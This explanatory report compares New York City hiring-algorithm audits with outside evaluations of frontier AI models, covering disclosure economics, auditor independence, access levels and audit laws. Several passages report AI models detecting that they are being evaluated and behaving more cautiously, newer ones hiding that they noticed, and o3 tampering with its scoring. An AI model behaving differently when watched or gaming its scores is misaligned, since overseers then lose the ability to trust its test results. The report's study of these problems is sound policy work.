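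In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't lie. The buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with the salesman's report, so the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant. Milgrom pointed out that this requires an extreme assumption, since the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

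Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The salesman is like the auditee with three audits and one published pass, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data exist. A reader who wrongly believed the published pass came from the only audit would put the chance of a fault at 17% when it was 33%.

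Unraveling weakens when outsiders don't know who holds a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. According to the summary of Dye's work in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), one reason is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise concluded that managers disclose only part of what they know when investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

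In the example, suppose 40% of the systems are never audited, for reasons unrelated to faults. That is 400 faulty systems and 400 sound ones. Of the remaining 1,200, 480 faulty systems and 30 sound ones fail their audits, and their companies don't publish the results. The systems without a published report then include 880 faulty ones and 430 sound ones, so a system without a report has a 67% chance of being faulty. A company that failed has a clear reason not to publish, because doing so would raise readers' estimate to 94%. If 90% of systems were never audited, the chance of a fault in a system without a report would be 52%, barely more than the 50% that readers started with.

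Companies may also avoid audits because they suspect a fault. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions an older theory that sellers may choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. If 600 of the 800 unaudited systems were faulty, silence would mean a 79% chance of a fault. To make this correction, readers need some idea of why companies went without an audit.

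Outsiders may know that a company holds some evidence but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund whose investors don't know when it started trading. The fund can hide poor early returns by pretending to have a shorter record. An auditee that failed two audits and passed one can similarly present the pass as its only audit.

Readers may not be suspicious enough when a company withholds a result they know it has. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other player had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, everyone except those with the lowest number should reveal it. But over 45 rounds, with changing partners and roles, first players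 stayed silent more often than the theory predicts, and second players guessed too high when that happened.

Telling the guessers the average of the revealed numbers made no difference. They guessed better when they learned how often players had revealed each number, or when they saw the true number after every round. A regulator or large customer might do better than these participants, but the experiment suggests that many ordinary readers would not infer a figure close to 94% from a company's silence.

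### Hiring audits and frontier evaluations compared

Auditees have different kinds of control in the two fields. The table compares audits under New York City's law with typical outside evaluations of frontier models.

| | New York City hiring audits | Frontier model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The law requires a yearly audit of covered tools, but the employer decides whether its tool is covered | Mostly company pledges and individual contracts |
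| Choice of scope | The law sets the groups to compare; employers can choose among permitted sources of data | The company and evaluator negotiate, and the company can refuse |
| Access | Usually applicants' records, which the employer or vendor supplies | Anything from ordinary user access to work inside the company's offices |
| Measure | Impact ratio, with no pass mark in the city's law | No standard formula; tests of capabilities, behaviour and specific safety claims |
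| Publication | The employer posts a summary on its own website | The contract decides; the company can often redact and sometimes block |
| Consequence | None for a low ratio under this law, though other discrimination laws apply | The company normally decides whether to change or delay anything |

Frontier AI companies had even more control over evaluations a few years ago. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* found that evaluations were voluntary and that evaluators without existing connections to a company had trouble getting access. It also warned that policy proposals let companies choose which evaluations to run and didn't ensure that anyone acted on the results. Companies have since given some evaluators much more access, but they have given up less of their control over what happens as a result of the evaluations.

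The auditee usually chooses the auditor, for both hiring algorithms and frontier AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. This is slightly overstated, since METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement, but it is close to the truth for models whose weights aren't public.

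AI companies also influence which tests count as good evidence. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that AI's makers and sellers have a major role in designing and promoting evaluations, which serve as both marketing and tools of governance. A hiring vendor has less such influence in New York because the city fixed the ratio.

Null compliance weakens the disclosure argument in New York, even though the law requires employers to post their audits. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent employer has a result to hide, which is the problem Dye described. Unraveling also depends on the audience penalizing silence. Milgrom's buyer can do this by buying less, but an applicant who distrusts a silent employer has to give up the chance of a job.

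Publishing a low ratio also carries a legal risk. Economic theory predicts that when disclosure has a cost, people will stay silent unless their news is good enough to outweigh it. An employer with a ratio of 0.82 might therefore withhold it, even though it passes the four-fifths test, if its lawyers thought the figure would attract attention. This possibility makes an employer's silence weaker evidence of a failing ratio.

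Readers know more about who holds results in frontier AI, where a few companies make most of the leading models and often announce outside tests. If one of them released a major model and published no outside evaluation, readers would have good reason to be suspicious. They have much less information about models used only inside a company, or about evaluations the company can keep secret. An evaluator can help by announcing its work in advance, as METR could with Anthropic's risk reports.

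Readers can sometimes also draw conclusions from a missing date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models companies that hold an accurate observation of something that keeps changing and must pay to prove how recent the observation is. Those with fresh observations pay, and those with sufficiently old ones keep quiet. New York's rule requires employers to date their audits. When a frontier report doesn't identify the checkpoint or the testing dates, a reader has some reason to suspect that an early version was tested, although carelessness could also explain the omission.

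### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier developers have better reasons for secrecy than hiring vendors do, because an evaluation may contain instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence of a fault. If all 2,000 companies in the example had audits and withheld 30% of their passing results for genuine security reasons, the chance that a silent company had a fault would be 72% instead of 94%.

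However, security rarely requires a company to hide that an evaluation took place, and it is a better reason to restrict publication than to restrict evaluators' access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators who work inside a company can see more, and under stronger security controls, than evaluators who test a model from outside.

Hiring auditors calculate a known ratio, but frontier evaluators often look for behaviour nobody has seen yet, so the share of faults they would miss is unknown. If a full audit missed 60% of faulty systems instead of 20%, the chance of a fault after a pass would rise to 39%, but the published report might look the same. Researchers can estimate the share missed by planting faults in a model and counting how many an evaluator finds, but real faults may be harder to find.

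Auditees face this uncertainty too. A vendor can calculate the impact ratio for each of its products and then commission an audit of the best one, as in the row of the table where a pass is worthless. But a frontier developer may not know whether its model schemes or which stage of training would reveal it. Its limits on scope may then be closer to the random half, so a pass would still have some value. A developer that has seen worrying signs in its own monitoring records, however, is in the same position as the vendor.

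A fixed ratio makes an audit easier to check, but it can measure the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) cites a 2019 study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

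That software could have passed an audit of how well it predicted costs. Hiring audits have a similar gap, because an impact ratio doesn't show whether the score relates to the job. If the audit's measure can't detect a fault, a favourable report leaves the reader at 50%, even when the auditor had full access and complete data. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the system's objective and what alternatives they considered, which a table of selection rates can't show.

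A frontier model may recognise that it is being tested, and this is the hardest of its differences from conventional hiring software to deal with. Hiring software behaves differently for an auditor only if somebody arranges it. Gasser et al. (2026) write in *AI's Measurement Trap* that there is now direct evidence that frontier models can tell when they are being evaluated and what the evaluation is for.

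Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person talking to them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer did so visibly, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

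Suppose a faulty model detects half of all audits and shows no faults during them. The chance of a fault after a pass rises from 17% to 38%, the same as when the auditor sees a random half of the system. The company hasn't restricted the audit in this case, so giving an independent body control over scope, staffing and publication wouldn't remove the problem. Embedded evaluators might make it slightly worse if a model classifies them as employees and behaves more carefully as a result.

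Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary interactions doesn't help evaluators anticipate new problems. Sampling and testing seem complementary, since sampling can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show in tests, and tests can create situations that haven't yet come up in real use.

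### Access and evidence

After companies promised to let evaluators inside, Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful. In the example, access makes a pass more informative only if the auditor uses it to catch faulty systems that would otherwise have passed. If not, access adds nothing, and readers may even be worse off if the company can advertise that the evaluator had "full access".

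Chiodo made a similar argument to Krywko, saying that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. This is an exaggeration, because evaluators can search large collections with AI, as METR did with GPT-5's reasoning. But they still need to know what to search for, and Chiodo thinks what they need most is access to people. He also wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, since auditors can't properly examine work that none of them understands. Few evaluation organisations have close to that range of staff.

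Chiodo worries, however, that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If auditors became more reluctant to fail a system, they might pass more faulty ones despite seeing more of the evidence.

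More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which treats access as only one of several conditions for a credible evaluation. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had and the terms of their work. They also want companies to embed several organisations, which would be encouraged to share where their conclusions differ. This matters because three audits, as in the example, are very informative when readers see all the results but much less so when the company picks one.

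A limited audit can still find faults, and those findings may be useful even when a pass is not. An auditor who examines a random half of each system in the example finds 400 of the 1,000 faults. A system that fails has an 89% chance of being faulty, not much below the 94% after a full audit. Narrowing the scope at random therefore weakens a pass much more than a fail. METR found o3 tampering with its scoring in an evaluation that METR considered rushed, and the short time doesn't invalidate that finding.

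Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* makes a related case for imperfect tests. It argues that well-known evaluations are not meaningless, even though developers often aim for better scores on them, which makes models hard to compare. This is a good argument for running the evaluations, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to trust a good score, particularly when the developer knew the test in advance.

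Whether a limited audit does more good than harm depends on how companies and readers respond to it. Suppose the companies repair all 400 faults that the half-scope audit finds, but another 575 faulty systems pass. Customers can keep up their own checks if they know that the auditor saw only half of each system. If they assume the auditor saw everything, they will put the chance of a fault in a system that passed at 17% when it is 38%, and some will drop checks that would have caught faults outside the audit's scope.

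## Which rules would take these decisions away from the auditee?

Readers who know an audit's limits can allow for them, but they would learn more if the auditee couldn't set those limits. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed rules to prevent auditees from doing so. Most of these rules would move only one or two of the auditee's decisions to someone else, and few were binding on any company by December 2026.

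### Who counts as independent

Evaluators started with conditions they could impose on themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025), a set of minimum conditions with a checklist. The auditee must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including equity stakes and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the auditee or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues), and how much access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

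According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. METR has used the checklist for its reports on AI companies' internal models. But AEF-1 doesn't bind the companies. An evaluator can refuse to work on worse terms, and the company can then look for a less demanding evaluator.

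*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard is also too easy to meet. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who left the auditee last month, or has a job offer from it, can answer "No". The journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the answer on the checklist was "No" even though one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job.

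The rule on control also applies only to the auditee, not to its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone wouldn't disqualify Goodfire.

These are real gaps, although Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of the job talks, so readers of that report could find out about them. The forum could easily add a longer look-back period. A complete ban on past ties would be harder, because many people who understand frontier training learned it at these companies. American heart associations use a compromise for their medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain OpenAI's systems to an evaluation team without helping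 to write its conclusions.

Disclosure can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. That pressure will last as long as the company chooses its evaluators.

### How much access, and for how long

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than AEF-1, because companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip the outside tests only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

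The code also covers testing after release. Signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought of both. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This power to delay is much weaker than the right of approval in OpenAI's published excerpts.

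The code is vaguer about access before release, which only has to be "appropriate". That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
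| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |

They treat time separately, with options from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

Longer and deeper evaluations take up company staff's time and create more opportunities for leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each visitor opened, and one employee who coordinates the work. These would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator who works for several companies could still unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

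The levels give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, but they don't settle who chooses the level. If a developer describes its new model as a minor update and offers AL1, an evaluator with black-box access and minimal information may be unable to show that the update was major. A regulator could reduce this problem by making AL2 the default and requiring the developer to justify anything less. Who is qualified to evaluate under the code is also open to dispute. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop and report on that question.

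### What a grade would tell readers

Most readers don't know what an auditor could have missed with grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence it justifies:

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What a reader may conclude from a favourable audit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline | The system did well in the audit, if the company's information was accurate |
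| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | The company's wider safety practices also did well, and the finding depends less on its word |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The finding covers more of the company's systems and processes, with fewer untested assumptions |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The auditor has also ruled out significant deception by the company |

Trusting the company's word can let many more faulty systems pass. In the previous section's example, a full audit passed 200 of 1,000 faulty systems and 950 of 1,000 sound ones. Suppose companies could use false information to hide the faults in one in five of the 800 faulty systems that the audit caught. Another 160 faulty systems would then pass, and the chance that a system that passes is faulty would rise from 17% to 27%. An AAL-4 audit would prevent those 160 extra passes.

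An AAL grade describes the audit and not its result, but a company might advertise an AAL-2 audit as a safety rating. Brundage and colleagues want standard reports that state the scope, level and conclusions together, and that expire when their assumptions no longer hold, as might happen when the company replaces the model. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

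A high grade doesn't make up for a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to construct. An auditor could rule out deception by the company and still use a test that the model recognises.

### Whether there is an audit at all

A company can avoid all these conditions by not commissioning an audit, unless a law requires one. No American law in force in December 2026 required independent audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier AI, require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but not to hire an auditor (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

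Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the law.

The Illinois audits will test whether a company follows its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that promises to give outside evaluators 20 days with every new model would fail its audit if it gave them 15, while one that promises to consult them "where appropriate" could pass after giving them none. The same weakness made the Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments of Google so uninformative, and it could encourage companies to promise less.

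The law still has some value, because a developer that makes a precise promise and breaks it risks exposure. Developers must also publish their frameworks, so readers can see which promises are vague. But the developer will write the standard and hire the auditor, so the law mainly takes away the developer's choice of whether to be audited.

A bill in the New York State Legislature would take more of these decisions away from developers. A state office would decide how much access developers must give to accredited verifiers and could revoke a verifier's accreditation. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking a job at a frontier developer for some time after they leave the verifier.

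Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have introduced a House bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of their draft Great American AI Act, which also protects employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. That protection could matter to embedded evaluators, who learn a lot from staff. The draft is also part of the dispute over federal preemption, or whether national rules should override state ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Depending on the outcome, Congress could replace the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

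Audit requirements are also uncommon elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on assessing AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and only 30 allow for an independent third party, some merely as an alternative.

### A public body as evaluator

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. It may do so to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

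This rule takes more control away from the auditee than any other in force. The Commission chooses the question and the examiners, and the company can't end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. Publication is less certain, because the Act protects trade secrets that the Commission obtains. The power is also designed for cases where something already seems wrong or unclear, so it doesn't guarantee that an outsider will examine a model before its release.

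A public evaluator also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers an American framework under which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting. An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect, even if its formal powers were broad.

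The institute nevertheless thinks that government assessment could be faster to set up than a private industry of assessors, because only about five frontier developers exist. That argument is reasonable for frontier AI but doesn't apply to hiring software, since New York City alone has far more employers than an agency could examine one by one. The city's enforcement staff could instead recheck a sample of posted audits, much as the Comptroller did.

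### Testing without the company's permission

Researchers can test a released product without asking the company, but doing so may break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions deters good-faith research on AI models. Companies' own programmes for researchers are a poor substitute because the companies decide whom to admit.

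"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. Researchers need both, because even if they are safe from lawsuits, they can't finish a study if the company closes their account halfway through.

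Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that the company doesn't choose its own critics, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practice. This should exclude most impostors but could also exclude capable amateurs, depending on who defines best practice.

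The EU code provides a partial safe harbour, but it relies on a promise not to retaliate by the companies that signed. In the United States, researchers still mostly depend on individual companies' policies, and experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for legal protection.

Outsiders can audit some hiring products without the vendor's help. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (Rhea et al., 2022) reports an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer job applicants' personalities from material such as CVs. The researchers changed details that should make no difference and compared the scores. Crystal often gave the PDF and plain-text versions of the same CV different personality scores.

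The researchers could see that something was wrong without knowing anyone's true personality, because a file format can't change someone's personality. This kind of test also covers validity, which the pymetrics audit left out. But it couldn't produce an impact ratio for real applicants, since only employers and vendors have the applicants' records. A safe harbour also wouldn't help with a frontier model that the company uses only internally.

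### Auditors the auditee doesn't choose

The best evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to have yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements commissioned by the researchers showed that 59% did.

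The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the other half had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

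The finding mentioned at the start, that auditors report more accurately when a common pool pays them, comes from this trial. But the trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much the pool alone contributed. A regulator that copied only the pool might get a much smaller effect, and one that kept payment the same but checked more often might do nearly as well as the full set of changes.

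These rules together would suit hiring audits fairly well. New York City could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on employers that use the software, and have a second auditor repeat some of the calculations. If the city rechecked 20 of 200 audits chosen at random, an auditor who had falsified ten would have about a 66% chance of having at least one rechecked. The second auditor would have to get the records from their original source.

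Gujarat's plants also had a reason to pollute less, because the regulator could punish them for exceeding a legal limit. New York's law sets no limit for the impact ratio, so more truthful audits wouldn't necessarily lead employers to change their software.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier models because their auditors are less interchangeable than technicians who measure chimney emissions. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, can't take over a study of scheming. A public body could assign teams within each speciality, though some may have only two or three credible teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their expertise, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

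The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, they could publish harsh findings without worrying about losing the next contract. It would need money that the companies couldn't withdraw, such as a compulsory levy. Its evaluators would also need a legal right of entry, or a company could still turn away any evaluator it disliked.
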